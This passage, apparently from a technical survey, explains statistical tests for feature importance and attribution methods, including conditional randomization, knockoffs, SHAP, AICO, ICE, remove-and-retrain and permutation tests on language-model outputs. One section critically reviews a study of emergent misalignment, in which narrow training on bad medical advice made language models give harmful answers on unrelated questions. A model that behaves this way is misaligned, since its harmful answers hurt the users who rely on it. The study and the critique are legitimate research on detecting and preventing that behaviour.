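4. Retrain the predictor on the new data and compute the statistic again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 B times, then apply the p-value formula for random shuffles.

Under the null hypothesis, the real column is one more draw from the conditional distribution, so it is exchangeable with the B new columns. This holds even if the predictor is poor, although a poor predictor makes real effects harder to detect.

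The retraining in step 4 takes a lot of computation. Dai, Shen and Pan (2022), in *Significance Tests of Feature Relevance for a Black-Box Learner*, consider it infeasible for complex neural networks. The holdout randomization test avoids retraining by training the predictor once and using its loss on held-out data as the statistic, so each new column needs only one round of predictions. In this test, a low loss is evidence for the feature, so the formula counts the resampled columns whose loss is no higher than the real column's.

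Dai and colleagues avoid the conditional model by replacing the feature with a constant, training a second network and comparing the two networks' losses on held-out data. Their null hypothesis is that the best possible predictions are equally good without the feature. With squared error, this can be true even when the feature carries extra information. For example, a feature that changes only the spread of the outcome does not improve predictions of its average.

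Knockoffs test all the features together. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature, made without using the outcome, that has the same relationships with the other features as the original. Boruta's shadow features lack this property because shuffling breaks their links to the rest. The analyst computes each feature's importance minus that of its knockoff. For a useless feature, the difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the large negative differences indicate how many large positive ones are false. To keep the false discovery rate at α, the analyst selects all features with a difference of at least z, where z is the smallest threshold that satisfies

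(1 + number of differences at or below −z) / (number at or above z) ≤ α

If ten differences are above the threshold and one is below its negative, the ratio is (1 + 1)/10 = 0.2. Even if none are below, the method must select at least five features to meet a limit of 0.2.

### The cost of a wrong conditional model

To see the effect of a wrong conditional model in the income example, suppose the outcome is income plus noise, and a fixed model predicts it by averaging income and spending. Once income is known, spending adds no information about the outcome, although the model uses both.

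| Values used for spending | Average squared error, apart from the noise |
|---|---|
| Real values | 0.025 |
| Shuffled values | 0.500 |
| Draws from the correct conditional distribution | 0.025 |
| Draws with the correct mean but twice the standard deviation | 0.098 |

Shuffling gives spending a high importance, which correctly describes the model's reliance on it. Correct conditional draws leave the error unchanged because spending adds no information. But if the conditional model doubles the standard deviation, the error almost quadruples. With enough test data, nearly every draw would then give a higher error than the real values, and spending would wrongly appear significant. Draws that vary too little can hide a real contribution.

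Two methods from Borgonovo and colleagues show how much depends on this step. Both start from the same rank conversion and have a guarantee under the same assumption about the features, but the residual shuffle reduced ZN's importance from 220 to 0.72, while the knockoff method reduced it only to 54.

Despite this risk, conditional draws can do much better than shuffles. Hooker and colleagues added useless features, each correlated with a useful one, to a simulated dataset and tested whether the added features improved a retrained model. When they used shuffled columns for comparison, the test often rejected the null hypothesis much more than 5 percent of the time, especially with many added features. Draws from the true conditional distribution kept the rate near 5 percent, as did knockoffs with an estimated distribution, so retraining alone does not remove the problem with shuffling.

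Conditional importance also has a drawback, which is that correlated features make each other look dispensable. Borgonovo and colleagues report that in the ten-feature simulation, a correlation of 0.9 between two features lowers the true conditional importance of each from 0.167 to 0.033. Two exact copies of a useful feature would both score zero. Hooker and colleagues recommend removing or permuting such features together and retraining, which measures their joint contribution.

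### Testing a single prediction

The tests so far average over a dataset. To explain a single prediction, Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, test whether the model's output is unusually high compared with its outputs for plausible replacements of a feature. They point out that the null hypothesis that the output is independent of the feature given the others is always false for a neural network. The network's output is a fixed function of its inputs, so changing almost any feature changes the output a little.

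Their Interpretability Randomization Test has five steps:

1. Record the model's output for the real input, such as its score for "impala".
2. Choose a feature or group of features, such as a patch of the image.
3. Draw K replacements for it from a conditional model and keep the rest of the input fixed.
4. Apply the p-value formula for random shuffles, counting the replacements with an output at least as high as the original.
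5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every group, then correct the p-values for the number of groups.

The last step uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which controls the false discovery rate if the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence.

Drawing thousands of replacements from an image generator is slow, so the One-Shot Feature Test draws only one for each group. It subtracts the model's output for the replacement from the original output and applies the knockoff threshold to these differences. If the real value is another draw from the conditional model, the difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. To detect effects in either direction, a two-sided version draws a second replacement and measures how far the original output and the first replacement's output are from the second replacement's output.

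Both tests use an unusual definition of importance, under which a nonsignificant result may mean only that the feature's value was ordinary. For example, if a borrower's income is 2 and spending is 1.9, spending is exactly the value the conditional model predicts. Replacements will give higher outputs about as often as lower ones, so the test will not select spending even if the model relies on it heavily.

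Burns and colleagues tested both methods on artificial data with a target false discovery rate of 0.2. One model was a neural network with 25 inputs. The other had 100 inputs in pairs, and its output rose only when both members of a pair passed a threshold. The one-sided results were:

| Features and model | Randomization test: false discovery rate | Important features found | One-shot test: false discovery rate | Important features found |
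|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, neural network | 0.139 | 97.9% | 0.212 | 96.2% |
| Correlated, neural network | 0.129 | 71.6% | 0.142 | 61.1% |
| Independent, threshold model | 0.002 | 39.3% | 0.006 | 83.6% |
| Correlated, threshold model | 0.000 | 0.0% | 0.073 | 2.5% |

The false discovery rate stayed below the target in all but one case, which slightly exceeded it. But both tests missed nearly all the relevant features in the threshold model with correlated features. The small number of draws probably contributed to the randomization test's poor results. With 100 draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, and with 100 features, the correction selects nothing unless at least five have p-values that small.

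For real images, Burns and colleagues replaced patches using an inpainting model, which fills in a missing patch from its surroundings. The one-shot test selected 72 of 222 hand-drawn patches in 50 photographs. In a photograph of two impalas, replacing the one on the right lowered the classifier's probability for "impala" from 0.904 to 0.307, while replacing the one on the left barely changed it. The test selected the impala on the right. LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model around the input, selected only the one on the left.

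A poor replacement can also create a false result. In a photograph of an airship, the inpainting model filled a patch of empty sky with something unrealistic. The probability of "airship" fell from 0.970 to 0.811, and the patch was wrongly identified as important. A practical advantage of the method is that an analyst can catch such errors by looking at the replacements. The results also depend on where the patches are placed. When the researchers moved them diagonally by one pixel, the sets of selected patches overlapped by only about 75 percent on average.

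The mathematical guarantee is weak in these applications. The proof for the one-shot test requires independent differences, but patches from one photograph share the same original output. For independent photographs with up to N patches each, the paper proves only that the false discovery rate is at most Nα. The hand-drawn patches averaged 4.4 per photograph, so at least one photograph had five or more. With α = 0.2, the bound is at least 1, which guarantees nothing. The same is true of the test on film reviews, which examined 95,518 words in 1,000 reviews with α = 0.15. It selected about 4 percent of the words, including "terrible" and "pleased". These choices are plausible, but the evidence for error control comes from the simulations.

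### Shapley values as tests

Each of the contributions that a Shapley value averages is closely related to a conditional resampling test. Suppose an analyst fixes a set C of features at their observed values and draws the rest from their conditional distribution. The contribution of feature j to this set is

γ = average output with C and j fixed − average output with only C fixed

The matching null hypothesis is that fixing j does not change the distribution of the output. If this is true, γ is zero.

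For a model whose output lies between 0 and 1, γ also limits the expected p-value. Let t be an output with j fixed and t̃ an output with j redrawn. The difference t − t̃ is at most 1 and is positive only when t > t̃, so γ cannot exceed the probability that t > t̃. The test counts the draws in which t̃ ≥ t, which happens with probability at most 1 − γ. With many draws, the expected p-value is therefore at most about 1 − γ. Teneggi and colleagues proved bounds of this kind for binary classifiers in *SHAP-XRT* (2023).

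The bound is loose. A contribution of 0.6 guarantees only an expected p-value of 0.4 or less, and guaranteeing 0.05 or less requires a contribution of 0.95. But even a tiny contribution can be highly significant. If the output is always 0.51 with the feature fixed and 0.50 otherwise, γ is 0.01, but every draw falls below the observed output. Averaging the contributions into a Shapley value loses more information, since contributions of 0.4 and −0.4 to two sets can cancel out, so the size of a Shapley value can't replace a p-value.

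This connection also assumes that the analyst draws the missing features conditionally on the fixed ones. Much SHAP software ignores the relationship between them and so has the same extrapolation problem as shuffling. In the Boston data, Borgonovo and colleagues found a house with a market value of $8,800 and a predicted value of $6,000. Its SHAP value for the tax rate was $448,000, and some of the predictions used to compute it were around −$1 million.

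### Masking a feature and testing the median

*AICO* (Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn, 2025), short for Add-In Covariates, tests a feature by replacing it with a baseline value, usually its average in the training data. For each test example, it subtracts the model's score with the baseline value from its score with the real value, where a higher score means a better prediction. The null hypothesis is that the median of these differences is zero or less. The test requires no shuffling, retraining or conditional model.

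The p-value comes from counting the positive differences. If the median is zero, each difference is positive with probability 1/2, like a coin landing heads. Suppose the real value improves the prediction in 60 of 100 examples. The probability of at least 60 heads in 100 tosses is 0.028, so the result is significant at the 5 percent level. The researchers also randomize the decision in borderline cases, which makes the false positive rate exactly 5 percent when the median is zero. The same counting gives a confidence interval for the median, a measure of effect size that permutation tests do not provide on their own.

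Giesecke and colleagues compared AICO with other methods on simulated data with 12 useful features and seven useless ones. They ran each experiment ten times, which gave 70 chances for a false positive. At the 5 percent level, a well-calibrated test should produce about 3.5 false positives.

| Method | What it needs besides the trained model | False positives, regression | False positives, classification |
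|---|---|---|---|
| AICO | A baseline value | 0 | 4 |
| Leave-out-covariates test | A retrained model without each feature | 2 | 33 |
| Holdout randomization test | A model of each feature given the others | 4 | 13 |
| Conditional permutation test | The same | 11 | 9 |
| Gaussian knockoffs | A normal model of all the features | 21 | 11 |
| Deep knockoffs | A neural network model of all the features | 8 | 4 |

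In the regression experiment, AICO found all 12 useful features every time and was more than 1,000 times as fast as the next fastest test, leave-out-covariates. The holdout randomization test produced four false positives in 70, about the 3.5 expected from a 5 percent test, although the paper says it produces more false positives. The expected 3.5 does not apply to knockoffs, which control the false discovery rate. AICO produced no false positives, partly because its null hypothesis is cautious. Useless features tend to make predictions very slightly worse, so their medians are often below zero and their p-values are high.

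These simulations used 500,000 test examples. In regression, AICO still found every useful feature with 500 examples, but in classification it missed one useful feature in half the runs with 10,000 examples and in every run with 1,000.

Masking still requires the model to extrapolate. For the borrower with an income of 2, replacing spending with its average of 0 puts it six standard deviations below the expected 1.9. In the example where the model averages income and spending, masking would worsen the prediction for about 81 percent of borrowers if the noise is negligible. AICO would therefore find spending significant. This fairly describes the model but is misleading about the data, because spending adds no predictive information beyond income. The paper proves that AICO finds no effect for such a feature, but only if the model has learned the true average outcome.

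AICO's results also depend on its use of the median and on the choice of baseline. A genetic marker that greatly improves predictions for 5 percent of patients and slightly worsens them for the rest has a negative median effect, so AICO would miss it. In another version of the test, the analyst also sets all the other features to their averages. This makes the result less sensitive to correlation but can hide interactions. If the outcome is the product of two features that both average zero, neither affects the prediction when the other is fixed at zero.

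### Confidence intervals for noisy scores

Even a well-chosen score has estimation error if the software computes it from random draws. For n independent draws with standard deviation s, an approximate 95 percent confidence interval is their average plus or minus 1.96 × s/√n. Suppose a feature's contributions across 100 random feature orders average 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The interval for its Shapley value runs from about 0.20 to 0.40. With 10,000 orders and the same average and standard deviation, it narrows to about 0.29 to 0.31.

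This formula is unreliable for small samples, particularly when a few draws are extreme. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) avoids the problem with MeTFA, which tests the median score. MeTFA adds random noise to the input N times, computes an explanation each time and counts how often a feature's score exceeds a threshold. If the median is at the threshold, each score exceeds it with probability 1/2, so the calculation is the same as in AICO. If a pixel's score exceeds the threshold in nine of ten explanations, the p-value is 11/1,024, or 0.011. A one-sided p-value below 0.05 requires at least five explanations. The same reasoning gives an interval for the median. With ten explanations, the range from the second lowest score to the second highest contains the median 97.9 percent of the time.

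The interval from MeTFA reflects changes in the input as well as estimation error. A plain gradient, for example, has no random draws, but its scores still vary between noisy copies of an image. Gan and colleagues also choose the threshold by dividing the scores they are about to test into a high and a low group. "Significantly important" therefore means that a pixel scores high compared with the other pixels in the same explanations. It does not show whether the model depends on that pixel.

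A narrow interval shows only that the method would return nearly the same number again. An edge detector has no sampling error, yet its output does not depend on the model. Computing the tax-rate score of 448 more precisely would not make it a better explanation of a house price of 8.8. For this reason, Gan and colleagues measured variation and faithfulness separately. For one attribution method, averaging the scores within the interval cut their variation under noise from 0.116 to 0.050. But across the methods they tested on images, faithfulness on the original inputs changed only slightly, as measured by deleting and inserting the highest-scoring pixels.

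## Removing highlighted inputs and comparing with random removals

A heatmap or highlighted text marks a few pixels or words as more important than the others. Analysts usually check this by removing the highlighted inputs and measuring how much the output changes (comprehensiveness), or by keeping only the highlighted inputs and measuring how much of the output remains (sufficiency).

For images, the removal is often gradual. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) describes the deletion test, which masks pixels in steps, starting with the highest-scored, and averages the model's output after each step. If the output for "dog" falls to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in three steps, the average is 0.33, and a lower average means a better attribution. The insertion test starts from a blank image and adds the highest-scored pixels first, so a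 higher average is better.

### Why the raw change misleads

Removing almost any part of an input degrades the output. Suppose deleting the five highest-scored words of a review lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.55, a drop of 0.40. If deleting five random words lowers it by 0.38, the larger drop is little evidence for the attribution.

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) measured how often this happens. It tested explanations that pick out sentences in a language model's step-by-step reasoning, using 120 combinations of model, task and measure. Each combination was judged both by the raw change, as in the 2020 benchmark ERASER, and by comparison with random removals. The two verdicts differed in 53 combinations, and in 49 of those the explanation passed only on the raw change. In one case, the raw score was 0.95 out of 1, but the highlighted sentences beat random ones only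 19 percent of the time. Some of the disagreement comes from the cutoffs, which were 0.5 for the raw score and 55 percent for the comparison.

The random sets and the sets chosen by any competing methods must be the same size as the highlighted set. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares explanations made of single words with ones made of phrase pairs. The ten best phrase pairs contain more words than the ten best single words, so deleting them would do more damage even if they were chosen badly. The paper therefore takes more items from the shorter explanations until all of them remove the same number of tokens, and draws random tokens to match the average number.

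In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026), the attribution ranking beat random orderings for 91 percent of the predicted tokens under deletion and 78 percent under insertion. Each token had only five random orderings, so the p-value for a single token cannot be lower than 1/6, and the evidence comes from the percentages across tokens.

### How ICE works

ICE, short for Intervention-Consistent Explanation, is a permutation-style test for highlighted text:

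1. Score every token with an attribution method and keep the top 20 percent, called the rationale.
2. Delete or replace all the other tokens and run the model on the result.
3. Compute the normalized score retention (NSR), the share of the original prediction that survives.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with 50 random sets of the same size.
5. Report the win rate, which is the share of random sets with a lower NSR than the rationale, and a p-value.

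The formula for NSR is

NSR = (s(kept) − s(empty)) / (s(full) − s(empty))

where s is the model's score for its original prediction, given only the kept tokens, an empty text or the full text. An NSR of 1 means that the kept tokens preserve the whole prediction, and 0 means that they do no better than an empty text.

Basu and Chakraborty give the example of "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model rates positive with a score of 0.78. The empty text scores 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, which recovers 0.22 of the 0.28 difference, so the NSR is 0.79. If this NSR is higher than those of 46 of the 50 random sets, the win rate is 92 percent, which they call strong faithfulness. But the other four sets did at least as well, so the p-value is (1 + 4)/(50 + 1) = 5/51, or about 0.098. A p-value below 0.05 would require at least 49 wins.

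The example also shows that one short text can provide only limited evidence. Five words form only ten pairs, so about five of the 50 random sets will be "gorgeous" and "seductive" again. ICE counts these ties as losses, so 46 wins is about the best result to expect for any pair. Comparing all ten pairs once would give a p-value of at least 1/10, and drawing more random sets cannot lower that minimum.

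ICE gets its statistical strength from averaging the win rate over 500 texts. Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks: rating sentences from film reviews, rating whole reviews, deciding whether one sentence follows from another (inference), and sorting news by topic. They used two attribution methods, the gradient and the model's attention weights averaged over all layers, which makes 56 configurations for each way of removing tokens. With deletion, the win rates ranged from 29.5 to 97.2 percent, and both extremes came from gradients on the inference task.

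The significance of individual texts is harder to interpret. ICE applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with a false discovery rate of 10 percent. With 50 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, and the procedure finds no texts significant unless about a fifth of them reach that minimum. With the 100 sets used for BERT, the minimum is 1/101, and about a tenth of the texts must reach it. This probably explains why the reported share of significant texts for BERT was either zero or above 11 percent. A share of zero does not mean that no rationale beat the random sets.

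### Win rates below 50 percent

In 18 of the 56 deletion configurations, the average win rate was below 50 percent. Basu and Chakraborty call these attributions "anti-faithful" and warn that they mislead users. Fourteen of the 18 used gradients, which often gave the highest score to a function word at the start of the sentence.

Calling the attributions worse than random is too strong for many of these 18 configurations. Six have win rates between 47 and 50 percent, ten between 40 and 47, and two below 40. If every attribution were exactly as good as a random choice, about half of all configurations would fall below 50 percent by chance. With 500 texts, the 95 percent confidence interval for an average near 50 extends about 2.5 points each way if the win rates of single texts are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and up to 4.4 points if they are closer to 0 or 100. A win rate of 49.4 or 47.5 percent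 is therefore weak evidence that an attribution is worse than random.

Counting ties as losses also lowers the win rate expected by chance. When ICE keeps one token out of five, a random set matches the rationale one time in five, so a rationale chosen at random would win only (1 − 0.2)/2 = 40 percent of the time. With two tokens out of ten, it would win 48.9 percent of the time. The effect vanishes for long texts, but on short ones it can push an attribution that is no better or worse than random below 50 percent. Counting each tie as half a win would fix this.

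The reported p-values test only whether the rationale does better than random sets, so they don't help establish that it does worse. Testing that claim requires counting the random sets with an NSR no higher than the rationale's.

Even the lowest English win rate, 29.5 percent for GPT-2's gradients on the inference task, depends on the prompt's wording. In a separate experiment with three wordings, the same configuration had win rates of 14.7, 24.0 and 68.6 percent. GPT-2 answered only 31 to 34 percent of the questions correctly whichever wording was used, about what guessing among three answers would give, so the attributions had little successful reasoning to explain.

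Other cases do support the label. For GPT-2's attention on French film reviews, the win rate was 15.8 percent (confidence interval 11.2 to 20.4). The paper also lists four English sentences in which the gradient method highlighted "a" or "uses" instead of words such as "heartfelt", and the rationale beat none of the random sets under either method of removing tokens. Even these results only concern sufficiency. The word "not" can reverse a review's rating but reveals little about it on its own, so an attribution that highlights "not" may fail a test that keeps only that word and pass one that deletes it.

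### When another intervention operator reverses the verdict

Basu and Chakraborty repeated every test with a second intervention operator, retrieval infill, which replaces the unwanted tokens with tokens from other texts in the dataset. A blacklist excludes tokens that would reveal the answer. For the movie sentence, infill produced "gorgeous a seductive an", and the NSR fell from 0.79 to 0.39. The win rate fell from 92 to 68 percent, giving a p-value of 17/51, or 0.33.

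| Attribution, model and task | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with infill |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, Llama 3.2 3B, inference | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Gradient, Llama 3.2 3B, inference | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Attention, Llama 3.2 3B, whole reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Attention, Llama 3.1 8B, whole reviews | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| Attention, Qwen 2.5 7B, inference | 77.3% | 77.5% |

The first row is the most extreme result in the study. An analyst would call the attention scores faithful after testing only with deletion, but worse than random after testing only with infill. The gradient's win rate on the same model and task hardly changed, so infill did not simply break the model. The tokens that attention selects are sufficient in an otherwise empty text but not among unrelated words, and the experiment does not show why.

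Such reversals were uncommon. In half of the 28 configurations that used attention, the two operators' win rates differed by less than three points. In five of the 28, changing the operator moved the win rate across the paper's 55 percent threshold for positive evidence. Deletion usually gave the higher win rate on short texts and infill on long ones, perhaps because deleting 80 percent of a long review leaves text that is very unlike a review.

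The researchers recommend reporting at least two operators and treating the gap between their results as uncertainty about the explanation. This is sensible, but agreement between these two operators is weaker support than it looks, since both leave the rationale in text that nobody would write and can agree because they fail in the same way.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Removing inputs, like shuffling columns, gives the model data unlike what it was trained on, which researchers call a distribution shift. Comparison with random sets of the same size accounts for the damage that any removal of that size would cause. It does not account for any further damage from the shift, because removing a particular set of pixels can be unusually disruptive even if those pixels are uninformative.

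The simplest precaution is to remove less of the input. Gevaert and colleagues mask at most 15 percent of an image because masking more makes it less like a real image. They also cite earlier research in which the scores depended greatly on whether the mask was black pixels or random noise.

Infill keeps the input closer to normal but adds new information. Basu and Chakraborty checked 490 infilled texts and found that 3.7 percent contained a word that could reveal the answer. The win rates for those texts differed by three points, which was not significant. Their blacklist contained no topic words for the news task, where such words matter most. An image generator can produce more natural replacements, but it can also invent content, as with the patch of sky beside the airship that Burns and colleagues tested.

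Another remedy is to train the model on damaged inputs. Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers on batches of images, half of which had random pixels and small squares set to zero. This lowered accuracy from 93.0 to 92.7 percent on one dataset, from 76.2 to 74.7 percent on ImageNet and from 83.5 to 81.5 percent on photographs of food.

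They then masked pixels in two orders, highest-scored first and lowest-scored first, and measured the area between the two output curves. A good attribution should give a large area, because the output falls quickly in one order and slowly in the other. The results for the food photographs were:

| Order of the pixels | Area, ordinary training | Area, training with masked pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0 | 0.0 |
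| Integrated Gradients, with signs | 11.6 | 67.7 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute values | 22.6 | 29.4 |
| Gradient × input, with signs | 8.7 | 66.0 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 31.2 | 31.3 |

Methods that ignore the sign of a pixel's score did better with ordinary training, but when the network was also trained on masked pixels, the signed methods did about twice as well as the best unsigned one. A pixel with a negative score is supposed to be evidence against the predicted class, so masking it should raise the output. In the ordinary network, the output fell immediately, and Brocki and Chung suspect that the damage from masking hid the effect. In the network trained on masked pixels, the output rose at first, as expected.

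This fits their explanation, but the two columns also describe different networks, and the attributions may be more accurate for the second. The method works best when the developer deploys the network that had the extra training, because an evaluation of that network is weak evidence about one trained without it.

### Remove and retrain

In the remove-and-retrain test, or ROAR, the analyst uses the original network to score the pixels in every training and test image, masks the highest-scored pixels, and trains a new network on the masked training images. If the attribution found the informative pixels, the new network should be less accurate than one trained on images with random pixels masked.

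When researchers introduced the test in 2019, many popular attribution methods did no better than random masking. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues reproduced this finding in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (AAAI 2026). With 90 percent of the pixels masked, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all did worse than random masking on three datasets. The researchers argue that these results are mostly due to flaws in the test.

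ROAR tests whether an attribution finds every pixel that could help identify the object, but an attribution describes what one network uses. If the network recognizes kites by their outline and ignores the tail, a faithful attribution gives the tail a low score. Masking therefore leaves the tail in the images, and a new network trained on them learns to use it.

Negative scores make this worse. ROAR masks the highest-scoring pixels first, so it masks strongly negative pixels last, and these often lie on the object. Suppose a network chooses between "kite" and "bird", with both outputs at 0 and both probabilities at 0.5. A patch of the kite's wing adds 1 to the output for "kite" and 2 to the output for "bird". The patch is evidence for a kite, but it lowers the probability of "kite" to e/(e + e²), or 0.27, so its score is negative. When the other pixels are masked, a new network can still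 learn to recognize kites from that patch.

Cai and colleagues suggest masking pixels in order of absolute score. They also suggest keeping the highest-scored pixels, masking the rest and retraining, so that a good attribution gives high accuracy. They replace full retraining with brief additional training of the original network. The fastest version adjusts only the final layer, using a tenth of the data, and takes about a hundredth of the time. Because the earlier layers stay fixed, the adjusted network remains closer to the one the attribution was meant to explain.

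With these changes, Integrated Gradients did best on all three datasets. The researchers present this as confirmation because theory led them to expect it, but the argument is partly circular. If the reason to trust the test is that it ranks the favored method first, that ranking is not independent evidence for the method. A later result is more informative because it went against expectation. On Swin, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, Integrated Gradients was almost indistinguishable from random masking, while a version averaged over noisy inputs did well.

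One possible cause is cancellation. For the function (x₁ − x₂)², the direct path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) keeps the two inputs equal, so the gradient is zero throughout and both inputs get a score of zero. But removing either input alone changes the output from 0 to 1.

Gevaert and colleagues reject retraining as a way to judge explanations of a particular model, because the retrained network can use different inputs from the original. They add that the shape and location of the masked regions can themselves be informative. This could be a greater problem for the version that keeps the highest-scored pixels. For example, an attribution method might always highlight the top left corner when the network predicts "kite" and the bottom right corner when it predicts "dog". Even if the highlighted pixels showed only plain sky, a retrained network could infer the original's prediction from their position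 and score very well. Training only the final layer limits this kind of learning but doesn't rule it out.

### Matching the random sets

A matched random control must at least remove the same number of inputs as the removal it is compared with. In *XU-RS*, Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026) used attribution to explain how uncertain two language models were about medical exam questions. They set the vector for the highest-scored token to zero and compared the effect with that of 20 random tokens. On a scale from 0 to 1, the highest-scored token changed the uncertainty by 0.038 more than a random one in one model and 0.045 more in the other, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. The researchers note that the random tokens did not match the highest-scored one in position, meaning or section of the question. The advantage might come from a general preference for, say, medical terms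 over words like "the". A simple word list could supply that preference without attribution.

**Contiguity.** Attribution methods may highlight whole phrases, while random tokens are usually scattered. A phrase like "not worth the money" still makes sense on its own, but four scattered words rarely do. *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022) controlled for this when testing how well people could judge a film review from selected words. Its random selections had the same total number of words as the highlighted text, divided into the average number of separate spans in that text.

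An analyst can match each text's highlighted spans more closely by keeping their exact lengths and moving them to random places, but this greatly reduces the number of possible sets. In a 20-word text, there are 4,845 ways to choose four words but only 136 ways to place two separate two-word spans, so the smallest exact p-value rises from about 0.0002 to 0.007.

*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) studies attribution methods on models that should have learned no link between the classes and particular words or positions, so a method that still favors certain words or positions is itself biased. If a method favors opening words, and the openings of reviews are informative, removing the words it highlights will affect the prediction more than removing random words from the whole text, even if the method has identified nothing specific to the review. To remove that advantage, the analyst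 can divide each text into fifths and draw as many random words from each fifth as the method highlighted there.

Surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gave a word, is the usual measure of how hard the word was to predict. Words with high attribution scores often have high surprisal, so comparing them with random words may only show that unusual words matter more than common ones.

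A study of emergent misalignment shows how much can depend on this. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a language model behave harmfully in unrelated situations. In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) searched 6,849 answers containing bad medical advice for the words responsible. They scored each token by how much training on the advice had raised its probability. They then trained new, smaller models on the same text but excluded the highest-scoring 40 percent of tokens from the loss, so the models read these tokens without learning to produce them. A control excluded a random 40 percent.

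Each new model gave 800 answers to questions that had nothing to do with medicine, and another language model judged them.

| Training | Misaligned answers, Llama | Misaligned answers, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| Without a random 40% | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Without the highest-scored 40% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The control rules out the explanation that removing any 40 percent of the training tokens would prevent the behavior. However, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with surprisal, and surprising tokens contribute most of the loss that drives training. If the highest-scored 40 percent had an average loss of 4 and the rest averaged 1, leaving them out would remove 73 percent of the total loss, while leaving out a random 40 percent would remove about 40 percent. The model may have stayed aligned partly because it learned less of everything. In line with this, the Llama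 model trained without the highest-scored tokens was much worse at predicting new examples of the bad advice, with a perplexity of 12.5 instead of 6.3 (lower is better). Most of the increase was on the targeted tokens, and predictions of medical words worsened only slightly.

Masud and Parvez acknowledge that their control matches the number of tokens but not the loss, and they leave a control matched on surprisal to future work. They did account for surprisal when describing the highest-scoring tokens. Words that express certainty, such as "completely" and "safe", were overrepresented among these tokens in both models. Among tokens of similar surprisal, the excess remained in Llama (median ratio 1.86) but mostly disappeared in Qwen (1.10).

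To build the missing control, an analyst would sort the tokens into five groups by surprisal and mask as many random tokens from each group as the attribution selected there. This is difficult when as much as 40 percent of the tokens are masked, because the random set will share many tokens with the attribution. Suppose there are 100 tokens, and the attribution selects 18, 12, 6, 3 and 1 from five groups of 20. The random control must also take 18 of the 20 most surprising tokens, and on average about 26 of its 40 tokens will be ones the attribution selected. Masking only the top 5 or 10 percent would leave more room for the two sets to differ.

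The study also used only one random mask and one training run for each condition, so its confidence intervals cover variation in questions and answers but not in masks or training. The difference is so large, and so similar in the two models, that another mask is unlikely to erase it, but one random mask cannot give a p-value below 1/2.

### Models with random outputs

These checks assume that the same input always gives the same output. A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so two answers to the same prompt can differ as much as answers to two different prompts. Comparing one answer generated with the token in the prompt to one generated without it therefore gives little evidence of the token's effect.

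Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, solve this with a permutation test on samples of answers. Applied to a single token, it works as follows:

1. Draw k answers to the original prompt and k to the prompt without the token.
2. Convert every answer to an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and measure how similar the answers are within and between the two groups.
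3. Summarize the difference between the groups in a single test statistic.
4. Pool the 2k answers, divide them at random into two new groups of k and recompute the statistic.
5. Repeat step 4 B times and apply the p-value formula for random shuffles.

Under the null hypothesis, removing the token leaves the distribution of answers unchanged, so all 2k answers are exchangeable. The shuffles need no extra answers, which matters because generating text takes most of the compute.

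The permutation test should shuffle the answers rather than their similarities. Forty answers per prompt give 780 pairs within the original group and 1,600 pairs between the groups, but each answer appears in many pairs, so one odd answer changes dozens of similarities at once. The similarities are therefore not exchangeable, and shuffling them would treat 80 answers as thousands of independent observations.

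The energy distance is a convenient test statistic. It equals twice the average distance between the two groups of answers, minus the average distance within each group. Suppose a model classifies a contract as "risky" or "safe", and the distance is 0 for equal answers and 1 for different ones. The model outputs "risky" 8 times out of 10 with the word "unlimited" in the contract, and 3 times out of 10 without it. The average distance is 0.62 between the groups and 0.32 and 0.42 within them, so the energy distance is 2 × 0.62 − 0.32 − 0.42 = 0.50. Of all the ways to divide the 20 answers into two groups of ten, 7.0 percent give an energy distance at least that large, so the p-value is 0.07. With 20 answers per prompt in the same proportions, the energy distance is still 0.50, but the p-value falls to about 0.004.

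The result depends on what the embeddings capture. If they place "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" close together, the test can miss a dangerous change. Rauba and colleagues accept this limit and take a nonsignificant result to mean only that the test detected no shift in the chosen similarity measure.

In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025), the same researchers apply the idea to every word of a prompt. They replace each word with several near-synonyms instead of deleting it, so a word can be essential to the answer and still score low if its synonyms work just as well. By default, the program collects 40 answers per prompt and runs 500 shuffles, and it omits the +1 correction from the p-value formula.

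The program also averages the p-values for a word's synonyms, but an average of p-values is not a p-value. If one synonym gives 0.001 and two others give 0.5, the average is 0.33, which hides the one replacement that changed the answers. With three independent tests and no real effects, the average would fall below 0.05 only about 0.06 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. In the paper's medical example, none of the five highest-ranked words was significant. The researchers took this as confirmation that the model was stable, but averaging made that result likely even if some replacements mattered.

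A significant result can be trivial, because deleting nearly any word changes the answers slightly. To test whether a highlighted word matters more than others, the analyst can compute the energy distance between the answers with and without that word, do the same for 50 matched random words, and rank the highlighted word among them. With 40 answers per prompt, the random words require 2,000 additional answers.

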